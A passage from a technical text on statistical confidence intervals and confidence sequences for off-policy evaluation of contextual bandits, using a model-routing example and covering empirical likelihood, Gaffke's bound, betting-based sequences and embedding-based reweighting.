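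Neither inequality uses the fact that the weights must average one in expectation. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) adds this as a constraint. Its confidence interval contains the values implied by distributions of weights and outcomes that satisfy the constraint and make the log reasonably likely.

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a distribution gives to record $i$. The likelihood of the log is the product of these probabilities. For a proposed value $v$, let $\ell(v)$ be the highest log-likelihood that any distribution can reach while meeting two conditions:

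$$\mathbb{E}_q[w]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_q[wy]=v.$$

Let $\ell_{\max}$ be the highest log-likelihood under the first condition alone. The 95% interval contains every $v$ for which

$$\ell_{\max}-\ell(v)\le 1.92.$$

The number 1.92 is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A value stays in the interval if some distribution with that value makes the log at least 15% as likely as the best distribution does. The distribution may also give some probability to a record that is not in the log and has the largest or smallest possible weight, so the analyst has to supply those two weights.

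In the running example, the average weight is 1 only if exactly 10% of requests go to B. The constraint removes the chance variation in the number of B records, which caused most of the variance of the plain estimate. The interval is about 0.655 to 0.74, roughly half as wide as the normal one. The one-sided limit is about 0.66.

The constraint matters even more when B is rare. In a log of 1,000 requests with no B record, all the weights are about 0.5, so no distribution over the logged records alone can have an average weight of 1. The best distribution that meets the constraint gives probability 0.001 to an unseen record with a weight of 500. The log doesn't show whether that record would be a success, so the interval runs from about 0.285 to 0.815, which contains the true value of 0.70. Over repeated logs with B at a rate of 1 in 1,000, this interval contains the true value about 99% of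 the time, compared with 55% for the normal interval.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the method on 40 classification datasets. They turned each into a log by letting a policy guess labels at random and recording only whether each guess was right. They computed 2,400 intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% and could check them because they knew every label.

| Method | Coverage | Median width relative to empirical likelihood |
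|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Normal approximation | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Binomial | 99.6% | 2.89 |

The binomial method divides each weighted outcome by the largest possible weight and treats the result as a success rate, so the exact interval for proportions applies. In the running example it gives a lower limit of about 0.61, which is tighter than the limit from either inequality.

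Empirical likelihood guarantees coverage only asymptotically. Karampatziakis and colleagues state that the coverage error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but they give no bound for a particular log. Their good results in small samples therefore may not hold for kinds of log they didn't try.

### The Efron–Stein bound for self-normalized estimates

Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound apply to averages of independent terms. A self-normalized estimate divides every term by the sum of all the weights, so its terms are not independent and neither bound applies directly. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a lower confidence limit based on this estimate that holds at every sample size and does not require the weights to be bounded.

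Their starting point is the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a quantity by measuring how much it changes when one input at a time is redrawn. An analyst who knows the logging policy can do this on a computer, by drawing a new action for a logged context and calculating its weight. Let $Z$ be the sum of the logged weights, $W'_k$ a redrawn weight for record $k$, and $Z^{(k)}$ the sum after replacing $W_k$ with $W'_k$. The largest change that one redraw could cause is about $W_k/Z+W'_k/Z^{(k)}$. The quantity $V^{\mathrm{SN}}$ adds up the expected squares of these changes, given the contexts and the weights of the records up to $k$, and $U^{\mathrm{SN}}$ is its average over fresh draws of all the actions. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, for any $x\ge2$,

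$$V(\pi)\ge B\,(\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}-\epsilon)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{2\,(V^{\mathrm{SN}}+U^{\mathrm{SN}})\left(x+\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{V^{\mathrm{SN}}}{U^{\mathrm{SN}}}\right)\right)},$$

with negative results set to zero. The margin $\epsilon$ covers the random choice of actions, and the final square root covers the random choice of contexts. The factor $B$, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of self-normalization. It is close to 1 when the two policies are similar.

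Because the redraws follow the logging policy, they include actions that the log happens to lack. In a log with no B record, some redraws produce weights of 500, which makes $\epsilon$ larger than the estimate and the limit zero. The bound is cautious on easy logs too. In the running example the formula gives about 0.31, well below Hoeffding's 0.51. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the redrawn weight's share, which would raise this to about 0.44.)

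The proof also assumes that exactly one action in each context has an outcome of 1 and all the others have 0. Kuzborskij and colleagues added this assumption when they corrected a mistake in the original proof. The assumption holds in classification, where only one label is right, but not for the router, since both models may satisfy the same user. The 0.31 therefore only illustrates the formula.

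Their main test of width and coverage, in 2021, used simulated logs of 10,000 records with an effective sample size of 655. In 100 repetitions, their lower limit never exceeded the true value. When the permitted error rate was 10% or less, it was also considerably closer to the true value than an empirical Bernstein bound on shrunken weights. Empirical likelihood gave even closer limits, but they varied a lot and exceeded the true value more often than allowed when the permitted error rate was small. The 2019 results are therefore not a general guarantee. On two of the eight real datasets, none of the bounds with guarantees could give a limit above zero at 99% confidence.

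### Gaffke's interval

Until July 2026, analysts had to choose between narrow confidence intervals and intervals guaranteed to have the stated coverage. Norbert Gaffke proposed a method in 2005 that produces narrow intervals, but he could not prove that they always have the stated coverage. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proves that they do.

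The method resembles a bootstrap with one invented record added. The analyst gives each of the $n$ records and the invented one a random share $D_i$. The shares are positive and add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely (a uniform Dirichlet distribution). The invented record has an outcome of zero. The lower limit is the value that the reweighted average falls below with probability $\delta$:

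$$L=Q_\delta\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\,w_iy_i\right),$$

where $Q_\delta$ is the $\delta$-quantile over random shares, with the log held fixed. The true value is at least $L$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the sample size. The weighted outcomes must be independent, nonnegative and have the same mean, but the lower limit requires no maximum weight. In the running example it is about 0.63, the same as the normal approximation, which has no such guarantee.

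For an upper limit, the analyst can replace $y$ with $1-y$, as Karampatziakis and colleagues do, find a lower limit on the failure rate, and subtract it from 1. This is better than giving the invented record the largest possible value, which makes the limit very high if the largest weight is 500. With 2.5% of error allowed on each side, the running example gives about 0.62 to 0.74. A log of 1,000 requests with no B record gives about 0.285 to 0.815. This second interval matches the one from empirical likelihood, but it has a guarantee and doesn't require a maximum weight. It is also close to the interval that clipping gives for such logs, and it doesn't require a threshold. Both limits remain valid even if the router can never choose B, because unlogged successes only make the lower limit more cautious and unlogged failures do the same for the upper one.

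*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) constructs an interval with guaranteed coverage and proves that the ratio of its width to that of the normal interval tends to 1 as the sample grows. In simulations with 1,000 draws of an event with probability 0.1, the interval's average width was 0.0382, compared with 0.0372 from the normal formula. The paper also constructs valid intervals that are never wider than this one and sometimes narrower, though the gain is small.

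In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) compared methods on very small samples of a quantity that can be 0, ½ or 1. For each method, Abraham calculated the exact coverage for each of 3,321 distributions and took the lowest value. These are the results for samples of 30.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100.0% | 0.847 |
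| Normal approximation | 31.4% | 0.237 |
| Likelihood, with the 1.92 cut-off | 49.3% | 0.236 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is almost useless for a log of this size because its last term shrinks slowly. The normal approximation fails when one value in the distribution is rare, for the same reason it fails for the router. The likelihood method in the table resembles empirical likelihood without the constraint on the average weight. Its failure suggests that the constraint, not the likelihood cut-off, protects the router's interval.

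Neither comparison used importance-weighted logs, so the interval widths may be different for such logs. The guarantee still applies if its conditions hold. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that when the records have different means, the lower limit applies to the highest of those means, not to their average. If the router's users were easier to satisfy in one week of the log than in the others, the limit could exceed the average value over the whole period.

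Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, also prove a guarantee for a form of empirical likelihood. Their version drops the constraint on the average weight and uses a lower cut-off. For a one-sided 95% limit, it keeps any value for which some distribution with that mean makes the log more than 5% as likely as the best-fitting distribution overall does. The ordinary method's cut-off is 26%. The resulting limit is valid at every sample size for any nonnegative data, and is about 0.61 in the running example. They combine it with a second test, based on the exact binomial test, that is as powerful as the normal approximation in large samples.

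### What heavy tails rule out

All the guaranteed limits require outcomes to have a known lower bound. Without a known upper or lower bound, no interval can be both finite and reliable, even if the variance is finite. Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that for any method that always gives a finite interval, some finite-variance distributions make the coverage as close to zero as one likes. This happens because an enormous value with a tiny probability can move the mean a long way but will almost never appear in the sample.

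Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, worked out what is possible between this extreme and the ordinary case. They define a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the variance comes from values of moderate size. Let $\xi$ be an observation minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\alpha$ is the largest $\gamma$ for which

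$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\xi^2\,\mathbf 1\!\left\{\xi^2\le\frac{n\gamma}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right\}\right]\ge\gamma.$$

If the analyst assumes only that $\alpha$ is at least some chosen level, the best achievable width is proportional to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n\alpha}}.$$

Hammouda and colleagues call $n\alpha$ an effective sample size, though it differs from the effective sample size computed from the weights. When $n\alpha$ is no larger than $\ln(1/\delta)$, the interval's width stays proportional to $\sigma$ however many records the log contains.

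The proof compares two distributions that differ only in a rare part with probability $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For 200 records and $\delta=5\%$, that is about 1.5%, or three records on average. A sample has about a 5% chance of containing none of them, and such a sample can't distinguish the two distributions, although their means differ. An interval must therefore be wide to cover both means, even when the data come from the easier distribution. For the same reason, no method can estimate $\alpha$ from the data and narrow the interval when $\alpha$ turns out to be high.

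In the router example, $\alpha$ can change abruptly as the log grows. If the router picks B once in 1,000 requests, then for a log of 1,000 records $\alpha$ is about 0.001 and $n\alpha$ is about 1, which is below $\ln(1/\delta)=3$. At about 3,700 records, when the log should contain three or four B records, $\alpha$ jumps to nearly 1.

An analyst with logged propensities has two advantages over the one in these theorems. First, success rates lie between 0 and 1, so an interval from 0.285 to 0.815 is possible even when the log has no B record. Second, the analyst can tell from the propensities how rare the rare part is, which is impossible from the outcomes alone. But the limit on shrinking still applies, because for a log of any length, some router picks B so rarely that most logs contain no B record. A valid interval must then stay about 0.5 wide, since B's success rate could be anywhere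 from 0 to 1.

### Choosing an interval

The table compares the methods on the running example and on a log of 1,000 requests from a router that picks B with probability 0.001 but never picked it in this log. The true value is 0.70 in both cases.

| Method | Lower limit, running example | 95% interval, no B in the log | Coverage guaranteed at every sample size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or bootstrap | 0.63 | 0.285 to 0.315 | No |
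| Hoeffding | 0.51 | 0 to 1 | Yes, with a known maximum weight |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.55 | 0 to 1 | Yes, with a known maximum weight |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.66 | 0.285 to 0.815 | No |
| Efron–Stein | 0.31 | 0 (lower limit only) | Only if one action per context succeeds |
| Gaffke, on successes and failures | 0.63 | 0.285 to 0.815 | Yes |

Before looking at the outcomes, the analyst should use the two policies and the logged contexts to calculate how many records with the largest weights to expect in the log. If the expected number is 100 or more, as in the running example, the normal interval is accurate and the choice of method matters little. If it is about ten, the interval's coverage is too low, and if it is one or none, the interval is misleading. The effective sample size is a poor substitute because it is highest when these rare records are missing.

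For a fixed log of independent records, Gaffke's interval is now the best default. It is about as narrow as the normal interval in ordinary cases and remains valid in hard ones, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein bound for a single estimate, although both are easier to use in longer proofs. Abraham provides software that computes the interval in under a millisecond when the data take only a few distinct values, as the router's weighted outcomes do.

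An empirical likelihood interval is also worth computing when the weights vary a lot, because constraining their average can narrow the interval by a third or more. The narrower interval is most credible when the log contains dozens of heavily weighted records. If a wrong decision would have serious consequences, a company should not rely on this method at very small error rates, where Kuzborskij and colleagues found that its coverage fell below the nominal level.

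Gaffke's lower limit still holds for revenue and other outcomes with no natural maximum, so analysts can use a log to show that a policy earns at least a certain amount. Both an upper limit and the bound for clipped weights require a maximum outcome known in advance.

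## Confidence intervals when the logging policy changes or results are checked repeatedly

The intervals in the previous section assume that one logging policy produced the whole log and that the analyst checks the result once, after a planned number of records. A company may break either assumption. Its router may learn from users' marks and send more requests to the model that seems better, so that later records depend on earlier ones. Or its analyst may recompute the interval every morning, giving it more chances to miss the true value, and stop as soon as it favours the new policy.

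### Why learning leaves the estimate unbiased

Let $\pi_t(a\mid x)$ be the logging policy for request $t$, which the router works out from the history $H_{t-1}$ of earlier records. Given that history it is an ordinary fixed policy, so the propensities cancel as before:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_ty_t\mid H_{t-1}]=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a)=V(\pi).$$

Each weighted outcome has expected value $V(\pi)$ regardless of what happened earlier, so the average of $n$ of them does too. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, stress that the proof requires a divisor $n$ that does not depend on the data. Self-normalized estimates and the plain average of one action's outcomes both use divisors that depend on the data, so this proof does not cover them.

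The router must fix each propensity before it draws the action, and log that number. If it instead logs a probability updated after seeing the outcome, the weight depends on the outcome and the proof fails. The isolation assumption still matters. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allows contexts and outcomes to depend on earlier contexts, but not on earlier actions or outcomes. It also excludes learning rules that always pick the action with the highest optimistic estimate, because such rules are deterministic and violate overlap.

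*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) treats each user's possible outcomes as fixed and only the choice of action as random. The estimate is then unbiased for the average over the users in the log, even if the users change over time and have nothing in common with one another.

### Why the normal approximation can still fail

Hadad and colleagues simulated an experiment with two equally good actions, whose outcomes had mean 0 and variance 1. The first half of the users got either action with equal probability. In the second half, 90% of users got the action with the higher average so far. The sample mean of an action's outcomes underestimated its true mean on average. This happens because an action with an unlucky start gets few later records, so its low average is corrected less than the high average of an action with a lucky start.

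Reweighting removed this bias, but the estimates did not follow a normal distribution. Each weighted outcome in the second half has a variance of 1.1 if the action won the first half and 10 if it lost. The distribution of the estimate is therefore a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, with heavier tails than a normal curve. Each simulated experiment had a million records, and adding more wouldn't help, because chance in the first half would still determine which curve applied.

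The normal approximation requires the total variance to be nearly the same in every run. For bounded outcomes, Li and Zhao give two conditions that are usually sufficient. The largest inverse propensity must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and the propensities must either converge to values that don't depend on chance events early in the run or depend only on fairly recent records. A router that learns only from its last few thousand requests meets the second alternative, as long as its propensities don't become too small.

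### Adaptive weighting

Hadad and colleagues restore the approximation by giving each record a second weight $h_t$, which the analyst computes from the history before that record:

$$\hat V_h=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,w_ty_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

(Their version also includes a prediction of the outcome, which the next section covers.) Suppose the target policy always takes one action, with propensity $e_t$. The variance of $w_ty_t$ is then roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, and setting $h_t=\sqrt{e_t}$ makes every record contribute the same amount to the total variance. In the two-stage experiment, the second-half records get a weight of 0.95 if the action won and 0.32 if it lost, so the total variance no longer depends on whether it won.

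Setting $h_t=e_t$ would give a more precise estimate, but the total variance would again differ between runs. Hadad and colleagues propose a compromise that fixes the total variance in advance and assigns more of it to records with high propensities. Dividing by the sum of the $h_t$ introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. Their proof requires the log's length to be set in advance and the propensities to shrink no faster than $t^{-\gamma}$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. In their simulations of 100,000 records, intervals with adaptive weights had roughly the right coverage, even for an action the system had chosen only about 50 times.

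Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to policies that use context. They replace $1/e_t$ with the expected squared importance weight,

$$v_t=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}.$$

Suppose a router starts by choosing A and B equally often and later picks B only 10% of the time, while the target policy splits its choices evenly. Then $v_t$ rises from 1 to 2.78. Later records count 0.6 times as much as early ones with $h_t=1/\sqrt{v_t}$, and 0.36 times as much with $h_t=1/v_t$. In the tests, $h_t=1/v_t$ usually had less error, but the proof of normality covers only $h_t=1/\sqrt{v_t}$.

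In 2021 Zhan and colleagues tested these weights on 86 classification datasets. Adaptive weights gave lower error than equal weights on most of the datasets, and half the error on many. Letting $h_t$ vary with the context reduced the error further. But in a separate simulation where all actions were equally good, the intervals from context-dependent weights contained the true value less often than their nominal rate.

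### The value of policy improvement

A company with a log from a learning system may want to know whether a better policy is worth building at all. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, published a method for this in October 2026. They estimate

$$\theta=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(q),$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of possible policies and $q$ is a baseline, such as choosing at random. If the upper confidence limit for $\theta$ is below the cost of developing a new policy, the company can drop the project.

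For each record $t$, the method finds the policy that looks best on the first $t-1$ records, then uses record $t$ to estimate that policy's advantage over the baseline. The choice of policy therefore never depends on the record used to evaluate it. The final estimate is an average of these single-record estimates, with more weight on those with a smaller estimated standard deviation.

The policies chosen early are not the best in the set, so the estimate is too low on average. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that this shortfall shrinks faster than the standard error, so the normal interval is valid in large samples. The proof holds even when several policies tie for best, which is a problem for most earlier methods. It also holds for any $\gamma$ below 1, whereas comparable results for a single fixed policy with contexts required $\gamma$ of at most about 1/2.

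Intervals are still wider when propensities shrink quickly, because the width is proportional to $n^{(\gamma-1)/2}$. If the propensities do not shrink, a log four times as long halves the width. With $\gamma=1/2$, halving the width takes a log 16 times as long. The method also assumes a stable population and a known rate $\gamma$, so the company has to design its learning system to have such a rate.

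Whitehouse and colleagues reanalysed an adaptive experiment on job assistance in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than those of the original Bayesian analysis, which had assumed a single best policy. They still found that personalizing the assistance improved employment among Syrian refugees.

### What repeated checking does to an ordinary interval

Suppose the logging policy is fixed, but the analyst computes a 95% interval every day as equal batches of records arrive. If the normal approximation is exact, each interval on its own has 95% coverage, but at least one of the first five misses the true value in 14% of logs, and at least one of the first 20 misses it in 25%. If the checking never ends, some interval is certain to miss. An analyst who stops at the first interval that excludes "no improvement" will report many of these misses as discoveries.

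A confidence sequence $C_1,C_2,\dots$ prevents this by limiting the chance of even one miss:

$$P\big(V(\pi)\in C_t\ \text{for every}\ t\big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

### Building a confidence sequence by betting

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one from a betting game. (The first two also worked on the empirical likelihood interval.) Take a candidate value $m$ and imagine a gambler who thinks that the true value is higher. She starts with a wealth of 1, and each record multiplies it by

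$$1+\lambda_t\,(w_ty_t-m).$$

She chooses $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/m$ before seeing the record. Since $w_ty_t$ is never negative, this range keeps her wealth from falling below zero. The analyst rejects $m$ if her wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=5\%$. The confidence set contains every value of $m$ that the analyst has not rejected.

If $m$ is the true value, $w_ty_t-m$ has expected value zero given the past, so the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 however she bets. Suppose she quits as soon as her wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability $p$. Her wealth is never negative, so its expected value is at least $20p$. That expected value is also at most 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It limits the chance that she *ever* reaches 20, so the result is valid at every stopping time, whatever the analyst's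 reason for stopping.

In the running example, the router picks B for 10% of requests. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 80%, and the target policy's value is 0.70. With $\lambda=0.1$, the bets against 0.5 and against the true value work as follows.

| Record | Probability | Multiplier for $m=0.5$ | Multiplier for $m=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B succeeds | 8% | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| A succeeds | 54% | 1.006 | 0.986 |
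| Either fails | 38% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Average multiplier | | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Average growth in log wealth | | 0.0132 | −0.0068 |

Wealth compounds, so we measure its growth by its logarithm, which rises by 0.0132 per request on average. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the analyst can expect to reject 0.5 after roughly 3.0 / 0.0132 ≈ 230 requests. The standard deviation is large, about 120 requests, because most of the growth comes from the few B successes. Rejecting 0.5 also rejects every lower value, since the same bets would have won more against those. When the analyst bets against the true value, wealth usually shrinks, but rare lucky runs keep its average at 1.

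For an upper limit, a second gambler bets on failures, with $1-y$ in place of $y$ and $1-m$ in place of $m$. In a two-sided 95% confidence sequence, each gambler has an error rate of 2.5%, so a value of $m$ is ruled out when either gambler's wealth reaches $1/0.025 = 40$ times its starting value.

Any rule for choosing $\lambda_t$ from past records is valid, but a bad one produces wide intervals. Bets of 0.21 would reject 0.5 after about 170 requests. With bets of 0.6, the gambler's wealth would usually shrink even though 0.5 is wrong, because the average growth in log wealth would be negative. Candidates near the true value call for much smaller bets. The best choice against 0.65 is about 0.03, and it takes around 3,700 requests. If $\lambda$ stayed at 0.1 forever, the lower limit would never rise much above 0.63. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore suggest bets that shrink as the log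 grows:

$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2\;t\,\ln(1+t)}}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$ is the variance of the earlier weighted outcomes, and an upper limit on $\lambda_t$ prevents ruin.

### The extra width

A confidence sequence must be wider than an interval built for one planned sample size. Herbert Robbins's 1970 mixture method gives a simple idea of how much wider when estimates are close to normal. The analyst tunes the sequence to be as narrow as possible at a chosen sample size.

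| Records, relative to the chosen length | Width, relative to an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.96 |
| The chosen length | 1.55 |
| 10 times | 1.65 |
| 100 times | 1.82 |

At the chosen length, matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many records. That is a lot of extra data for an analyst who will look only once or twice, but it is more reasonable for one who checks daily. An analyst who plans exactly 20 checks could use a 99.75% interval at each, but those intervals are also about 1.54 times as wide as a 95% interval.

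For very long logs, the best possible width of a confidence sequence shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for an interval computed only once. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a formula that achieves this rate, but in their simulations a sequence with a slightly worse rate was much narrower at practical log lengths, so the rate is a poor guide for choosing a method.

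Karampatziakis and colleagues narrow their sequence with a second bet, on the importance weight itself. Each record then multiplies wealth by

$$1+\lambda_{1,t}(w_t-1)+\lambda_{2,t}(w_ty_t-m).$$

The second bet is fair because the weights have expected value 1, a fact that empirical likelihood also uses. Unlike the single bet, it requires a known maximum weight. In 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 records, with weights up to 100, the coverage of the two-bet sequence approached 95% from above. The coverage of the single-bet sequence stayed higher, so that sequence was wider than necessary. Over 500,000 records, even the two-bet sequence was wider than the empirical likelihood interval, which is valid only if the results are checked once.

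They also tested a use they call gated deployment. The current policy keeps running while the analyst maintains a confidence sequence for the candidate's value minus the current policy's value. The candidate goes live only when the sequence is entirely above zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with a true difference of about 0.17 and an error rate of 1%, this took 657 records. A live test of both policies, with its own confidence sequence, took 440. The live test was faster because its outcomes needed no reweighting, but it used the candidate for 220 of those records. Gated deployment exposes users to a worse candidate only if the confidence sequence is wrong.

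### Learning and checking at the same time

The betting proof uses only the expected value of each weighted outcome given the past, and a learning router does not change that value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that the single-bet sequence remains valid when the logging policy learns, so one method handles both a changing logging policy and repeated checks. The maximum weight can be unknown or even infinite. In their example, a trial assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but 1/1,000 to a small high-risk group, so most weights for the new treatment are 5 and a few are 1,000. The width of their sequence depends mainly on how much the weighted outcomes actually vary, not on the maximum weight of 1,000.

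Their method also gives an interval for a finished log of planned length. The analyst tunes the bets to that length and keeps the highest lower limit reached along the way. This is useful for logs from learning systems because the guarantee for Gaffke's interval requires independent records. The main alternative, adaptive weighting, often gives narrower intervals, but its coverage is only approximate, and the propensities must not shrink too fast.

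The betting sequence assumes that the policy's value stays constant. In a simulation where the value jumped after 1,000 records, it failed to contain the average value up to that point. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide another sequence that tracks the policy's average value over the log so far, even if the value changes. It uses the sum of the weighted outcomes instead of a product of bets. An analyst who suspects drift should use this second sequence, but should not treat the average as a forecast.

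### Separate groups and whole distributions

Confidence intervals are wider when they must hold for several groups at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) studies comparisons of two AI models on several kinds of task, where the tester can adapt how often each kind appears. If only the overall difference matters, one confidence sequence for the reweighted results is enough. Keeping a separate sequence for each of $J$ equally important kinds, and then combining them, makes the overall interval at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide in a simple symmetric case. With four kinds, the tester in that case would need at least four times as many records for the same overall precision.

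A company may also care about quantities other than the average, such as the median revenue per page or the share of requests that take more than ten seconds. Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct a confidence band for the whole distribution of outcomes under the target policy, valid for every threshold and every log length at once. The band doesn't require bounded outcomes, so it works for revenue.

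*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, October 2026) gives bands that also allow the distribution to change from record to record. The bands cover the average of these distributions so far, and one version handles importance-weighted outcomes with no maximum weight. In the unweighted case, each new outcome splits the gap between two earlier outcomes, and the band's width at a threshold depends on how many times outcomes have split the gap around it. If a million outcomes are independent and come from one continuous distribution, that number is below about 60 at every threshold, and the band is narrow. If outcomes keep landing in the gap around one threshold, the band there can stay so wide that it excludes nothing. Hultberg and colleagues note that no method can avoid this entirely, because without restrictions on how the distribution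 changes, the observed shares may never settle near the true averages at every threshold.

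## Narrowing the interval with causal structure and predictions

A confidence interval narrows when the log is longer or when the weighted outcomes vary less. Reducing their variation requires some knowledge of the system. Wang and colleagues prove that if contexts rarely repeat and the analyst knows nothing about how outcomes depend on them, no estimator can improve on plain reweighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Engineers usually know something about the system, such as what users can see on the page or roughly which answers users will like.

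### Reweighting on what users see

In the Bing reserve-price experiment, each page's weight compared the probability of its random multiplier under two distributions. Users never see the multiplier, or the scores that the engine compares with the reserves. They see the ads. If two multipliers would have put the same ads on a page, the chance of a click is the same under both, and the analyst doesn't need to tell them apart. Bottou and colleagues therefore replace the probability of the multiplier with the probability of the displayed set of ads, $s$:

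$$w=\frac{P^*(s\mid k)}{P(s\mid k)},$$

where $k$ stands for the query, the eligible ads and the bids together, and the star marks the target policy. The estimate is still the average of outcome times weight.

For example, an engine that randomizes its scores can show several different sets of ads for one query. Suppose the second set appears 22% of the time under the logging policy and would appear 34% of the time under the new one. A page that showed this set gets a weight of 34/22, or about 1.55, whichever scores produced it. To find each percentage, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the scores that lead to that set. If a single random multiplier is applied to the reserves, those scores correspond to a range of multipliers. If every score has its own random multiplier, the analyst has to integrate a multivariate normal distribution.

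The gain can be large. With Bing's settings and doubled reserves, the original method gives a weight of 0.098 to a page whose multiplier was 1 and a weight of 20 to a page whose multiplier was 2. If a page would show the same ads at any multiplier above 0.8, the new method gives it a weight of 1.38 at every logged multiplier above 0.8, because about 72% of the logged multipliers exceed 0.8 and 99.8% would do so with doubled reserves. In Bottou and colleagues' charts, the new weights visibly narrowed the inner intervals and extended the range of reserves for which the same log gave useful estimates.

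The reweighting variable must intercept every causal path from the change to the measurement. To compute the probabilities, the analyst must also know each step between the change and that variable (here, the code that lays out the page). The displayed ads meet the first condition for clicks but not for revenue, because scores also affect prices. An advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its ad in place.

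Suppose a page shows the same ad under a low reserve, which makes a click cost \$1, and under a high reserve, which makes it cost \$2. The logging policy uses each reserve half the time, and the target policy always uses the high one. The ad is equally likely to appear under both policies, so reweighting on the displayed ads alone gives every page a weight of 1. The estimated revenue per click is then \$1.50 instead of the true \$2. Bottou and colleagues fix this by reweighting on the displayed ads together with the prices of the ads that users clicked. The \$1 clicks then get a weight of 0 and the \$2 clicks a weight of 2, which gives the right answer. Unclicked ads earn nothing, so their prices can be left out, which keeps the weights small.

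### Groups of similar actions

A recommender may choose among thousands of films, each of which it shows rarely. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, reweight on a description of the action instead of the action itself. The description $e$, called an embedding, might be a film's genre or a product's category and price. The weight is

$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi)}{p(e\mid x,\pi_0)},$$

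where $p(e\mid x,\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks an action with description $e$. This weight equals the average of the ordinary weights of the logged actions that share the description, and averages vary less than the numbers that go into them.

The paper's small example has three actions. The logging policy never takes the first and takes the others with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The target policy takes the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so overlap fails for the first action and the second has a weight of 4. Each action can have any of three descriptions, with probabilities that depend on the action. Overlap therefore holds for the descriptions. Their weights are 1.5, 0.56 and 1.2, so the largest weight falls from 4 to 1.5.

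This works only if the action affects the outcome entirely through its description, which is the rule about causal paths again. If actions $a$ and $b$ share a description but have different average outcomes, the pair adds

$$\pi_0(a\mid x,e)\,\pi_0(b\mid x,e)\,\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)\big(w(x,b)-w(x,a)\big)$$

to the bias for that context and description. In the running example, putting A and B in one group gives a bias of 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.8) × (5 − 0.556) = −0.08. The estimate drops from 0.70 to 0.62, which is the logging policy's own success rate. Coarse groups generally hide differences between the policies in this way. An analyst can check whether well-explored actions in the same group have similar outcomes, but the log can't show this for the actions that the logging policy avoids.

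Some bias may still be worth accepting. In Saito and Joachims' 2022 simulations with 10,000 records, plain reweighting had 1.38 times the mean squared error of their method with 10 actions and 12.38 times with 5,000. In another simulation, descriptions with 20 features captured the whole effect of an action, but the error was lowest when the method ignored four of them. On a log from an online fashion store with 240 items, the method was about as accurate as plain reweighting when it used every feature, and more accurate in about 80% of resamples when it selected features automatically. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the approach to systems without ready-made descriptions by learning them from the log.

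### Adding an outcome model

Let $\hat r(x,a)$ be an outcome model's prediction for action $a$ in context $x$. For any such model, good or bad,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)+\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\big[r(x,a)-\hat r(x,a)\big].$$

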